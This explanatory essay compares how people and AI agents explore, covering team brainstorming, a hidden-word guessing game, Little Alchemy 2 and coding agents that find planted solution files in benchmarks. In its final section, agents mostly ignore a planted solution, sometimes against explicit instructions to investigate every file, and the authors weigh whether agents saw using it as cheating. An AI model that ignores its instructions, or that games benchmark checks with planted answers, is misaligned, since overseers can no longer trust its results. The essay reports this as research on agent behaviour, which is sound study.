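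The human teams may not have been at their best, since they were paid volunteers with 12 minutes per problem and no particular expertise in supply chains or plastic. Single AI agents already scored between 0.253 and 0.306, so discussion wasn't the main source of the AI teams' advantage. Lack of variety was the main problem with the AI archives on Picbreeder, and an average of scores for single ideas doesn't measure how varied the 4,541 AI ideas were as a set. Ideas that kept recurring should still have scored lower, because the judges rated novelty relative to the other solutions.

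Hu and colleagues also measured how the conversations moved by computing an embedding for every turn in 308 human discussions and 3,574 AI ones. One measure was how close the turns stayed to the centre of the whole conversation. In both groups, conversations that ranged more widely ended in better ideas. When a conversation's turns were one standard deviation closer to the centre, its idea scored about 0.46 standard deviations lower for people and 0.40 lower for AI teams. With a larger embedding model, the AI figure shrank to about 0.21.

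The better human teams moved gradually from one turn to the next but changed direction often. The better AI teams had widely scattered turns, but their path as a whole was short, and no two points on it were very far apart. Whether consecutive turns were close together made no difference to how well the AI teams did. People seem to need each step to connect to the last, while the agents could jump straight to a new subject.

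Hu and colleagues standardised each measure separately within each group, so their results show which conversations went with better ideas inside each group, but not whether AI teams or people ranged more widely. The path measures by themselves accounted for 11.6% of the variation in creativity among human teams and 8.6% among AI teams, so they left most of it unexplained. The link may not be causal, because a team that has many good ideas will tend to range widely simply by having more to talk about.

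The AI agents, however, followed discussion methods set by the researchers. In the most successful method for GPT-4.1, one agent proposed a new idea, then all the agents rated it alongside the current idea and a few recent ones. The highest-rated idea became the current one, so the team could return to an idea it had dropped. Creativity rose from 0.212 without discussion to 0.308. With o3 at its highest reasoning setting, the same method made little difference (0.322 against 0.343), perhaps because that model already compares alternatives before it answers.

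Giving the GPT-4.1 agents different personalities did not make their ideas more creative. Their average creativity score was 0.267 with different personalities and 0.269 with none, and the ideas became more useful but less novel. On Picbreeder, a hundred personalities made the archive much more varied. The results are compatible because a team that must agree on one idea to submit can't keep all its members' ideas, as an archive can.

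Even in this experiment, a team's work ended when it submitted its idea. Nobody built a prototype, discovered a flaw in it or noticed that the idea would work better for another problem. The teams also couldn't tell from the problems whether they were on the right track, so the study, unlike a game with right and wrong answers, can't show who would switch strategy after bad news.

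## A word-guessing game played by people, AI and mixed groups

Researchers can use a guessing game with feedback to see which players change course after a bad guess. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents look for a secret word, and told them after each guess how close it was in meaning. They took the idea from the online game Semantle and from an experiment in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024).

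### The rules

Each game has ten rounds, and the player in each round makes ten guesses. From the second round on, the player also gets a hint, which is the best guess from earlier play and its score. The score for a guess is:

score = 201.69 × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the embeddings of the guess and the hidden word. The embeddings come from Word2Vec, a model that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. The hidden word scores 201.69, and an unrelated word scores close to 0. In the Word2Vec embeddings that Ueshima and colleagues used, "cat" has a cosine of 0.76 with "dog", 0.53 with "rat" and 0.16 with "desk", so if "cat" were the hidden word, those guesses would score about 153, 107 and 32. The maximum is arbitrary, and Li and colleagues kept it secret so that players would have a reason to keep exploring even after finding the word.

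Some people played all ten rounds of a game alone, while others each played one round in a chain of ten people. In the AI-only games, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the model in the main Picbreeder experiment, played every round. In the mixed games, people and Gemini agents each played about half the rounds, and the researchers did not tell the people that some guesses might come from an AI.

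The study used ten hidden words, including "door", "river" and "metamorphosis", with about five games per word in each condition. Its current version covers 200 games and 503 people. An earlier version had 131 people and slightly different averages.

### Looking for "compass"

When the hidden word was "compass", guesses in the AI-only games stayed in small clusters of related words, particularly musical instruments. People's guesses ranged much more widely. The mixed groups' guesses ranged about as widely as people's and generally ended up closer to "compass".

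Li and colleagues don't explain how the agents arrived at music, but the word "instrument" could easily have led them there. A compass is a navigational instrument, but in everyday use the word usually means a musical one. An agent that scored fairly well with "instrument" might then guess "violin" and "trumpet". Its scores would stop improving, which should have prompted it to consider another sense of the word. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports a similar problem in a much simpler choice task, where the meanings of the options' names sometimes influenced the models more than the rewards they had received.

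### Scores and variety

The average best score in a round was 65.25 for AI alone and 87.76 for mixed groups. These scores equal cosines of about 0.32 and 0.44, so even the mixed groups' typical best guess was less similar to the hidden word than "rat" is to "cat". Li and colleagues plot the averages for the two human-only conditions but don't give the exact figures. In the earlier version, both averages lay between those of the AI-only and mixed groups and did not differ significantly from each other.

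The earlier version also gives the highest score that anyone reached in each game, averaged over the games:

| Who played | Average highest score in a game | 95% interval | Cosine with the hidden word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 94.8 | 79.0 to 110.6 | 0.47 |
| A chain of people | 113.2 | 96.4 to 129.9 | 0.56 |
| One person alone | 113.8 | 96.8 to 130.9 | 0.56 |
| People and AI | 119.8 | 102.1 to 137.4 | 0.59 |

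On this measure, the mixed groups led the AI agents by 25 points but people playing alone by only 6, which is well within the uncertainty. The round-by-round averages favour the mixed groups more clearly, but some of the significance tests in the earlier version treated every round as independent. Rounds in the same game share a hidden word, and hints carry over between them, so those tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

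The AI-only games improved quickly for five rounds and then levelled off, while the mixed games levelled off around rounds 6 to 8. The chains of people did best in rounds 9 and 10, as the game ended, and might have caught up with the mixed groups in a longer game.

Li and colleagues measured variety partly by the share of different words among all the guesses at the same hidden word. The share was 0.86 for people playing alone and 0.37 for AI, or about 430 and 185 different words in 500 guesses. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because a person playing alone could remember all ten rounds, while the AI started each round with only the hint and could repeat earlier guesses. Chains of people are a better comparison, since each person also saw only a hint. In the earlier version, the AI-only guesses were much less spread out in meaning than the chains' guesses (a difference of 2.22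 standard deviations across the ten words), so memory can't be the whole explanation.

### Responding to a poor hint

People and AI differed most clearly in how they used the hint. Li and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, label the players' strategies. It labeled 99% of AI rounds as exploitation, whether the hint was good or bad. People tended to explore when the hint was poor and exploit when it was good. They left areas that seemed to have little to offer, whereas in the game with shapes made of ten squares they had left categories that still had plenty.

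The 99% shouldn't be taken too literally, because an AI judge may apply its own standard for which guesses stay close. The earlier version has similar evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. Li and colleagues compared each round's best score with how varied its ten guesses were. In the chains of people, higher scores went with less varied guesses, as one would expect if people search widely until they find something good and then narrow down. Part of this pattern is automatic, because guesses that all lie near the hidden word also lie near each other. In the AI-only games, though, the correlation was practically zero (−0.0025), so the agents' guesses were about equally varied whether they were doing well or badly.

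*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a related difference in how people and models searched for words within a category. The models took small steps between closely related words, while people mixed small steps with occasional long jumps. The study covered only one category.

### Why persistence can be a trap

Suppose every hint is either in the right area or the wrong one. Each round of searching near a right hint finds the word half the time, while searching near a wrong hint never does. Each round of exploring has a one in five chance of producing a right hint. If the first hint is wrong and nine rounds remain, a player who always searches near that hint has no chance of finding the word. A player who explores until a hint is right and then searches near it finds the word about 78% of the time.

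When the first hint is right, the player who persists and the player who switches do the same thing and almost always succeed. Persistence is harmless when hints are good, so an experiment with only good hints would not reveal the problem. The player who switches must be able to tell a good hint from a bad one. In the real game, that means judging whether a score of, say, 60 is worth building on without knowing the maximum.

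The rules also made exploring risky. Li and colleagues sometimes describe the hint as the best guess from all earlier rounds and sometimes as the best from the previous round. If it was the best so far, a player who moved to a promising new area had to beat the record within ten guesses, or the next player would not learn about that area. If it came only from the previous round, a failed exploration could lose the group's progress. The agents' caution was therefore sometimes reasonable, but they were wrong to be equally cautious with every hint.

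JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built tasks with deliberate traps. In one, the model explores a tree by asking for the reward at one point after another. Some branches give high rewards at first and then barely improve, while others start low and rise steadily. OpenAI's GPT-5 achieved 58% of the maximum reward with 36 queries and 77% with 60. A few lines of code that chose the next point at random, favouring points whose parent had a high reward, achieved 94% and 97%. The researchers explicitly told the models to maximise the reward.

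Splitting the same number of queries between several independent runs and keeping the best result helped the models. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that on these tasks such a split can't improve on the best possible single run, so the models must have been wasting queries. A model that commits early to one branch has more chances to pick a good one if it starts several times. Each round of the word game used a fresh copy of the model, but the hint sent it back to the same area.

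### What people added to the mixed groups

If people can both explore and refine, adding a player who only refines wouldn't help in the simplified game above, because a group made up entirely of switchers would do at least as well. For a mixed group to do better than an all-human one, the AI agents must be better or faster than people at working near a good hint. The quick gains in the first five rounds of the AI-only games suggest they may be.

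In the earlier version, AI rounds in mixed games scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than rounds in AI-only games. People also scored slightly higher when they played with AI, by 0.13 standard deviations, but this difference could be due to chance. Both people and AI used a larger share of different words in the mixed games.

Li and colleagues interpret this as people and AI adapting to each other. But the agents could have improved without changing their strategy, because a person who escaped from a poor area left them a better hint. Hints from different people would also lead the agents to different words in different games. The guesses within a typical AI round were about as spread out in mixed games as in AI-only ones, which supports this simpler explanation.

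Mixing two AI models was another way to add variety, like the prompted personalities on Picbreeder. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 agents had an average best score of 72.83, about a third of the way from the score of AI alone to that of mixed groups of people and AI. In the earlier version, the gain over Gemini alone was too small to distinguish from chance, and GPT-5.1 alone did worse than Gemini. If both models stay near whatever hint they get, adding a second model can introduce different words but does little to move the group out of a poor area.

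But mixed groups don't always do better. Ueshima and colleagues had 1,875 people play a similar game in networks of 15, sometimes with two simple bots that passed guesses from one part of the network to another. People who could see their neighbours' guesses did better than people playing alone, unlike in Li and colleagues' chains. Bots that passed on the guess most similar to the others helped when the game was easy. The researchers also planted decoy words and gave extra points to words similar to them, to lure players away from the target. When a decoy raised the scores of a wide range of words, the bots didn't clearly help, probably because the guess most similar to the others was no longer close to the target.

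### Would stronger models explore?

The agents had very little guidance beyond the instruction people also received, "Please enter your one-word guess". Gemini 2.5 Flash was also not Google's strongest model at the time. Li and colleagues tested some obvious remedies in the earlier version. Giving agents the complete history of guesses made no significant difference. Scores fell when each agent passed on advice, whether a single word or several sentences. None of these changes included an instruction to look elsewhere when the hint was poor, which would be the most direct test.

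Instructions might help, since *Semantic Bandits* found that changes to the prompt could steer models towards exploration. But instructions to explore made no difference in Akke and colleagues' chemistry experiments, even though they used stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning before answering also kept the models closer to what they had already tried. The models adjusted too much in response to new results, which suggests another reading of the word game. Perhaps the agents were giving too much weight to the current hint rather than sticking to their own first idea.

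JafariRaviz and colleagues also found that reasoning could lower scores. On the tree task with 36 queries, GPT-5 mini scored 67% of the maximum without reasoning and 53% with it. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes research in which reasoning made models choose more like people in simple settings, but the models still had trouble exploring purposefully in complex ones.

The tendency to stay put also appears in a task with almost no distracting meaning. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had models choose between two planets 100 times, with a chance of finding gold each time. Even when both planets had a 25% chance of gold, Gemini 2.5 at its least random setting switched after a failure only 3% of the time. In 95% of its runs, it chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100. People in earlier research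 split their choices about evenly.

Persistence did not reduce the model's rewards there, since neither planet was better. When one planet gave a reward three quarters of the time, Gemini earned 74 rewards against an expected best of 75. Making its output much more random cut its rewards to 50. The models could reply with only a single letter, so they could not reason about when to switch.

There is some evidence that models can both explore and exploit. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) found that fairly small models have distinct internal states for exploring and exploiting during word searches, and that altering those states could push most of the models towards or away from switching. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models were useful for suggesting candidates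 to try when there were many options with meaningful names. Their models only had to explore, which may be easier than deciding when to explore.

No one appears to have replicated the word game with newer models. Akke and colleagues' experiment is the nearest test, but it compared the models against statistical methods rather than people. A replication could give the agents equal memory, tell them to abandon poor hints, and then check whether they recognise them.

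### From a hidden word to a story

The word game is only partly open-ended. Players may guess any word, and they don't know the maximum score, but there is a single right answer, and the score for each guess indicates whether they are getting closer to it. They can't refine a guess or use it for something else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that writing, design and science are much richer and often have several goals at once.

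In a later experiment, some of the same researchers had people or copies of GPT-4 Turbo write short stories in stages, with different contributors planning, drafting, reviewing and revising (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*). Independent readers rated the all-AI stories more creative on average, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the all-human stories. The all-human stories differed much more from one another, scoring 0.53 for diversity compared with 0.19 for the all-AI stories.

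In one chain of people, an accident led to a better idea. The person drafting the story strayed from the plan and wrote about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI waking into consciousness, which returned to the original prompt, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

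They also gave a person one role in otherwise all-AI chains. When a person planned the story, the stories stayed as creative as the all-AI ones and became more varied, and they remained more varied after the AI drafted and revised them. When a person did the revising, the stories became more varied but less creative. This suggests that an early change of direction helps AI agents more than a late one, at least with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model.

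In these chains, people more often dropped or transformed parts of a story, while the AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated what it received. This resembles the word game, but another experiment found nearly the opposite. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), people and AI agents chose stories from their neighbours in a network, rewrote them and passed them on. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI agents in that experiment kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and storylines. The AI-only networks began with more varied stories, but the mixed networks overtook them. Whether people or AI agents depart more from earlier ideas therefore seems to depend on the task.

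Variety can also shrink when people use AI. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. People working without AI all had distinct ideas, but 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ChatGPT users each consulted the same model separately, whereas players in the word game built on what others had found. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly warns that several AI contributions may add less variety than their number suggests. Li and colleagues tried only a roughly even split between people and AI, so their results don't establish how few human rounds would have been enough to move the agents away from the musical instruments.

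## Little Alchemy 2: combining elements without a goal

In Little Alchemy 2, an online game that Jakub Koziol released in 2017, players start with water, fire, earth and air, combine two elements at a time, and keep any new element they make. Unlike the word game, it has no hidden word to find and no score for each guess. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and eventually life and clay make a human. The game has 720 elements, including glass, cookie dough and Frankenstein's Monster.

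The elements form 259,560 possible pairs, counting each element paired with itself, and only 3,452 of these (about one in 75) make anything. All ten pairs of the starting elements work, so early attempts usually succeed. A player with 50 elements has 1,275 possible pairs, and most of them fail.

### Choosing elements for what they lead to

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 anonymous people, who were neither paid nor given a target. The average player made 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements, and nine people found all 720.

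Brändle and colleagues wanted to know how people chose what to combine. Players might have favoured elements they had rarely used, which the researchers described with an *uncertainty bonus*:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

Here T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has used that element. The bonus for a pair is the sum of the bonuses for its two elements.

Players might also have favoured making elements with high *empowerment*. An element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can help to create. A human has an empowerment of 83, which includes love, a ninja and a hacker. An alien has an empowerment of 1, because it leads only to a UFO. A pair's empowerment is that of the element it makes.

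Suppose a player has made 100 attempts and is deciding whether to combine life with clay, which they have used eight times, or with space, which they have never used. With natural logarithms, the uncertainty bonus is √(4.61 / 9), or about 0.72, for clay and √4.61, or about 2.15, for space. A player guided by uncertainty picks space and gets an alien, while a player guided by empowerment picks clay and gets a human.

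Because real players don't know in advance what a pair will make, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on part of the game's recipes to predict, from the meanings of the elements' names, whether a pair would work and what it would produce. They calculated a pair's value by multiplying the chance that it works by the average empowerment of its likely results. If life and clay had a 40% chance of working and, when they worked, a 75% chance of making a human (empowerment 83) and a 25% chance of making something with an empowerment of 10, the pair's value would be 0.4 × (0.75 × 83 + 0.25 × 10), or about 26.

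The researchers then compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen. Empowerment (coefficient 0.38) and uncertainty (0.22) both helped predict the choice. When people made a new element that led to many others, they were also more likely to use it straight away and to keep playing.

Part of the empowerment effect arises because people choose pairs that seem likely to work. The coefficient was 0.08 when Brändle and colleagues compared working pairs only with other working pairs, and failures with failures. It was 0.12 when they instead controlled for the predicted chance of success. Both checks used versions of the measure that differ from the original, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the preference for elements that open up further combinations looks real and fairly modest. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, even in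 a version of the game whose layout didn't encourage it.

### The same game without meanings

Brändle and colleagues also built two smaller games with the same recipes and 345 elements to discover. One had ordinary names and pictures. In the other, they scrambled the pixels of each picture and gave the elements meaningless names such as "Flut" and "Nank". They paid about a hundred people to play each version.

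| | Ordinary names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When people couldn't tell what the elements were, they stopped favouring empowering ones. For example, they couldn't guess that a human would be useful because they didn't know which element was the human. The number of elements they found is weaker evidence, since they also gave up much sooner. In both versions, players found a new element about once in every five or six attempts, but those who saw the ordinary names kept this up for longer, into the stage when new elements are harder to find.

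People recognise promising elements in Little Alchemy 2 largely by using what they know about the world. This complicates comparisons with language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about the world and possibly about the game.

### Language models from 2024 and early 2025

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had five models play the original game for 500 attempts. Before each attempt, the model received the rules, its current elements and the history of its attempts. The paper first appeared in January 2025, and all five models are now old.

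| Player | Average elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

The human average of 42 covers each person's first 500 attempts, but 90% of the players stopped sooner. GPT-4o did worse than the average person despite having more attempts than most people made. The average also understates what people can do if they keep going. Brändle and colleagues paid people to play the smaller game with ordinary names, and those players made nearly as many attempts as the models and found 89 elements, about the same as DeepSeek-R1. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but o1's lead over persistent players would probably be smaller than the table suggests.

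Pan and colleagues also measured what guided the models' choices. Only o1 gave more weight to empowerment than people did. The other models gave it much less, and most gave it almost none.

Raising the temperature made the models rely more on the uncertainty bonus but had no clear effect on how much they relied on empowerment. They repeated fewer failed pairs and tried more new ones, but most of the new pairs also failed, so their scores rose only moderately. Random choices had widened the agents' archives on Picbreeder, but variety helps less in Little Alchemy 2, where 74 of every 75 pairs produce nothing.

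Pan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a more detailed prompt, telling it to reason step by step, check its past attempts and look for elements that open up new possibilities. It found 43 elements on average, which was not a statistically significant improvement, but with only about five runs, the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

### Did the models decide too early?

To explain the weak results, Pan and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, which processes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. At every layer, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-expresses this activity as a set of features, few of which are active at once. They then looked for the features that best matched each element's uncertainty bonus, its empowerment, and whether the model chose it.

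The correlation with uncertainty was highest in layer 2, at 0.73, and the correlation with empowerment was highest in layer 72, at 0.55. The best predictor of the choice was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model chooses before it has computed how useful an element will be, which they call thinking too fast.

A feature in layer 1 can predict a choice before the model has made it. The uncertainty bonus depends only on how often an element has been used, which the model can compute from the history with very little processing. If the model tends to choose elements it has used less often, any early feature that tracks use will predict its choices, regardless of which layer makes them.

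The researchers' intervention also fits poorly with an early decision. Switching off the empowerment feature in layer 72 made the model rely on empowerment even less, which should not have happened if the model had already decided by layer 1. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, which suggests that the feature does something more basic than guide exploration. In the smaller Llama model, uncertainty was easiest to predict at layer 7, the choice at layer 15, and empowerment at layer 22. This order partly matches the larger model's, but the choice did not appear immediately.

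In their written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly went back and forth between possible pairs and past attempts, while GPT-4o moved quickly to an answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had 48 elements, noticed that nobody had tried city with water, and guessed that the result might be a port or harbour. It had also considered "continent", an element with more potential, but did not use it. The comparison supports the view that longer deliberation helps, although the researchers did not examine the layers of either reasoning model and say the cause of "thinking too fast" is still unclear.

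### Did o1 already know the recipes?

Little Alchemy 2 had been popular for years before OpenAI trained o1, and lists of its recipes are easy to find online. Pan and colleagues did not test whether the models had memorised these recipes.

Memory alone can't easily explain the results. A player who knew every recipe could have made a new element on almost every attempt and finished with about 500. o1 found 177, so most of its attempts produced nothing new. GPT-4o had probably seen much of the same web text but found only 35. Still, o1 might have remembered some recipes, or reasoning first might have helped it recall them better than GPT-4o did.

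The high empowerment figure for o1 doesn't rule out that it had memorised recipes. A player who had memorised them would often use the human element, because so many recipes include it, and would appear to be planning ahead without doing so.

Ordinary knowledge may also contribute to o1's lead. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), which had groups of models play the game, notes that the game's recipes are inspired by physical reality. For example, fire and water make steam, so a model could guess that recipe without having seen it. People guess this way too, so this knowledge is an unfair advantage only if the aim is to measure exploration by itself.

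Giving language models the version with meaningless names would show how much they depend on knowledge of any kind. Separating memory of the game from ordinary knowledge would require a new set of sensible recipes, not listed on any website, for familiar objects. Neither experiment appears to have been published.

### Games with unfamiliar rules

The closest test of renamed elements uses a simpler game about brewing potions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to attempt, then picked ingredients in order and learned whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contained clues to others. At the end, players took a surprise test on all six potions.

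People got 40% of their recipes right in practice and 64% on the test. GPT-5 did better than people in practice but worse on the test, because it tended to repeat a potion it had already solved, much as the Picbreeder agents repeated their favourite pictures. However, Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its drop on the test was smaller when they prompted it to reason step by step.

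Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that filled Picbreeder archives with foxes, moved between potions about as often as people did and had nearly perfect test scores. In the potion game it could see when it had solved a recipe and which of the other five remained, whereas Picbreeder gives an agent no sign that it has finished with foxes. The model's tendency to stay with one thing may therefore depend a good deal on whether the task shows when something is done.

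Replacing the names with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets" did not change these conclusions. But the recipes were arbitrary, so the original names revealed little about them. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games, is a limited guide to Little Alchemy 2 for the same reason. Its rules deliberately break ordinary associations (a large enemy might require a small weapon, for example), and models did not reliably do better with real names than with nonsense syllables.

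In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) went further with Alchemy-Random, a game in which each new world has its own randomly invented recipes and the model must make a particular element. They also built a game about crossing a frozen lake in which the controls are scrambled, and the model writes itself a note after each task. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the fourth task in a new world from 28% to 76%. It also improved the model's results on Alchemy-Random, which the model had not practised. A set target makes these games easier than free exploration, but the results suggest that developers can train models to learn unfamiliar rules by trying things out.

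Newer models do well at games whose rules players must discover. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) created 70 such games in *DiG-bench*, and for each game, at least one person won on the first attempt. According to *Schema* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum effort. With additional software for working out the rules, it won all 21 at maximum effort. These games have definite winning conditions, though, and one person solving a game doesn't show that the average player could. There don't seem to be any scores for 2026 models on Little Alchemy 2 itself. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses the game, but with simulated players that approximate human decisions.

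### Recognising a find by its future

Nobody on Picbreeder could have foreseen that the doughnut would lead to a skull, but a player of Little Alchemy 2 who makes a human can reasonably expect it to lead to many other elements, since people are involved in so many things. Recognising a valuable find in Little Alchemy 2 means estimating what it will lead to, whereas the Picbreeder agents had to judge how well a picture resembled a familiar object.

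People's advantage in this kind of judgement does not hold across models or versions of the game, which suggests the advantage is not a lasting one. Pan and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and o1 that OpenAI had released only four months apart, and GPT-4o did worse than the average person while o1 did much better. People no longer preferred empowering elements when the elements' names were meaningless. Both results suggest that this judgement depends on knowledge and the ability to reason with it, and AI models have gained a lot of both since 2024.

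The game doesn't test the rest of the process, though. Players can't refine lava, and getting from clay to a human takes one move. Every attempt also has a clear result, and making lava a second time adds nothing to a player's collection, so players have little reason to keep making the same thing. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, but it still repeated itself on Picbreeder.

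## Coding agents that find an answer and do not use it

On Picbreeder, nobody could say for certain which pictures an agent should have followed up, and it is similarly hard to judge research agents that drop promising directions. If experimenters plant a complete solution where an agent may find it, they know that the find is worth pursuing. In April 2026, a team of researchers did this with coding agents. They did not tell the agents about the planted solutions, and they counted separately how often the agents saw a solution and how often they looked into it.

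### Planted solutions in three benchmarks

The team used three existing benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic checks. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks on a Linux command line, and SWE-Bench Verified of repairs to real Python projects. AppWorld contains everyday errands, such as messaging certain friends, that an agent does by using commands for nine simulated apps. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the researchers put a file with a name like solution.sh in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, they added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

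An agent had *discovered* the solution if the file or command appeared in the output it received. It had *interacted* with the solution if it went on to look into it, for example by calling the command. The team gave a model several attempts at each task, usually ten, and scored each task with a formula that programmers often use for success rates:

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that included an interaction, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k attempts, picked at random from the n, included an interaction. Discovery@k uses the same formula, but c counts the attempts in which the agent saw the solution.

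Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts and interacts in 4 of them. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 15 come entirely from the 6 attempts without an interaction, so interaction@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 0.67. Interaction@1 is 4/10, and interaction@10 is 1 because the agent interacted at least once.

The table shows the rates for single attempts, averaged over tasks. Both models have openly available weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ran at its highest reasoning effort.

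| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Looked into it | Solved the task, without and with a planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6%, 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1%, 63.5% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5%, 43.1% |
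| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 63.3%, 62.3% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the notice in 97.54% of its runs and used it in 0.53% (consistent with 556 and 3 of 570 runs). In one run, it listed all the apps in its reasoning, including "solution" between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app, then went straight to the commands for the phone.

Part of the difference between benchmarks is in their instructions. The Terminal-Bench prompt required agents to investigate every file they found, while the AppWorld prompt only required them to find out which commands existed. So an agent that ignored the solution on Terminal-Bench was also disobeying its instructions.

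Agents ignored the solutions only some of the time. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b looked into the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of the tasks. If it had looked in 37% of attempts on every task, it would have done so at least once on about 99% of them, so it seems to have been so focused on some tasks that it never looked.

### What moved the rate

Reasoning effort had a large effect on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b followed up 17.65% of its discoveries at low effort and 45.69% at high effort. On AppWorld, it never used the solution at low or medium effort and almost never did at high effort.

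Prompts helped too. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of runs. General encouragement to be curious or reflect raised this to about 30%, and an instruction to investigate every file raised it to 37%. When the researchers interrupted the agent at the moment of discovery and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, it interacted with the solution in 53% of runs. When they told it to find the file and run it, it did so in 95% of runs, so it was able to carry out the step.

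Agents with fewer tools explored more. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b looked into the solution in 17.4% of runs with only a command line and in 11.3% when it also had a dedicated file editor. The researchers conclude that the settings that bring out the most curiosity also give the best results on the unmodified benchmarks. That holds for the Terminal-Bench prompts but not for tools. With different supporting software, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the original SWE-Bench tasks with the editor and 5.8% without it.

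The researchers trained copies of one model, Command A Reasoning, on different kinds of task, with mixed results. With solutions planted, the copy trained only on AppWorld tasks did better on AppWorld at the first attempt than the copy trained on a broad mixture of command-line jobs (44.2% against 34.5%). Over ten attempts the broadly trained copy overtook it, and was also more likely to have looked into the solution at least once (41.5% of tasks against 27%). Training on similar tasks did help on SWE-Bench, where a copy trained on SWE-Bench-style repairs interacted with the planted solutions more often than the command-line copy did.

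The researchers suspect that such training teaches a model to expect to find whatever it looks for, because nothing in the example runs contradicts the expert's plan. They also kept only the shortest successful run for each task in the training sets, which would tend to discard runs in which the agent stopped to examine something odd. They tried three ways to restore that habit through training, such as removing files halfway through a task and restoring them later, and none worked.

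Making the model's output more random made almost no difference, perhaps because the agent still had to decide to open the file.

### Did the agents think it was cheating?

An agent that ignores solution.sh may lack curiosity, or it may have concluded that using the file would be dishonest or that the file was a trap. Someone who finds the answer sheet during an exam might well recognize it and choose not to use it.

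The team tested part of this. For each run in which an agent saw the solution but did not use it, another model read the agent's reasoning and actions over the next three turns and sorted its behaviour into five types. It found no case of an agent suspecting a trap, for either agent model on any benchmark. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On SWE-Bench, over 96% of the runs contained no mention of the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention it in half the cases, and in another 45% mentioned it and moved on. The researchers checked 50 of the judgements by hand and agreed with the evidence for all of them.

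None of the five types was "this would be cheating", so an agent with that worry would have been classified under suspicion or preference, and both were rare. The researchers also argue that deliberate avoidance should not weaken as a model reasons for longer. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a model might decide after more reasoning that the file is fair to use.

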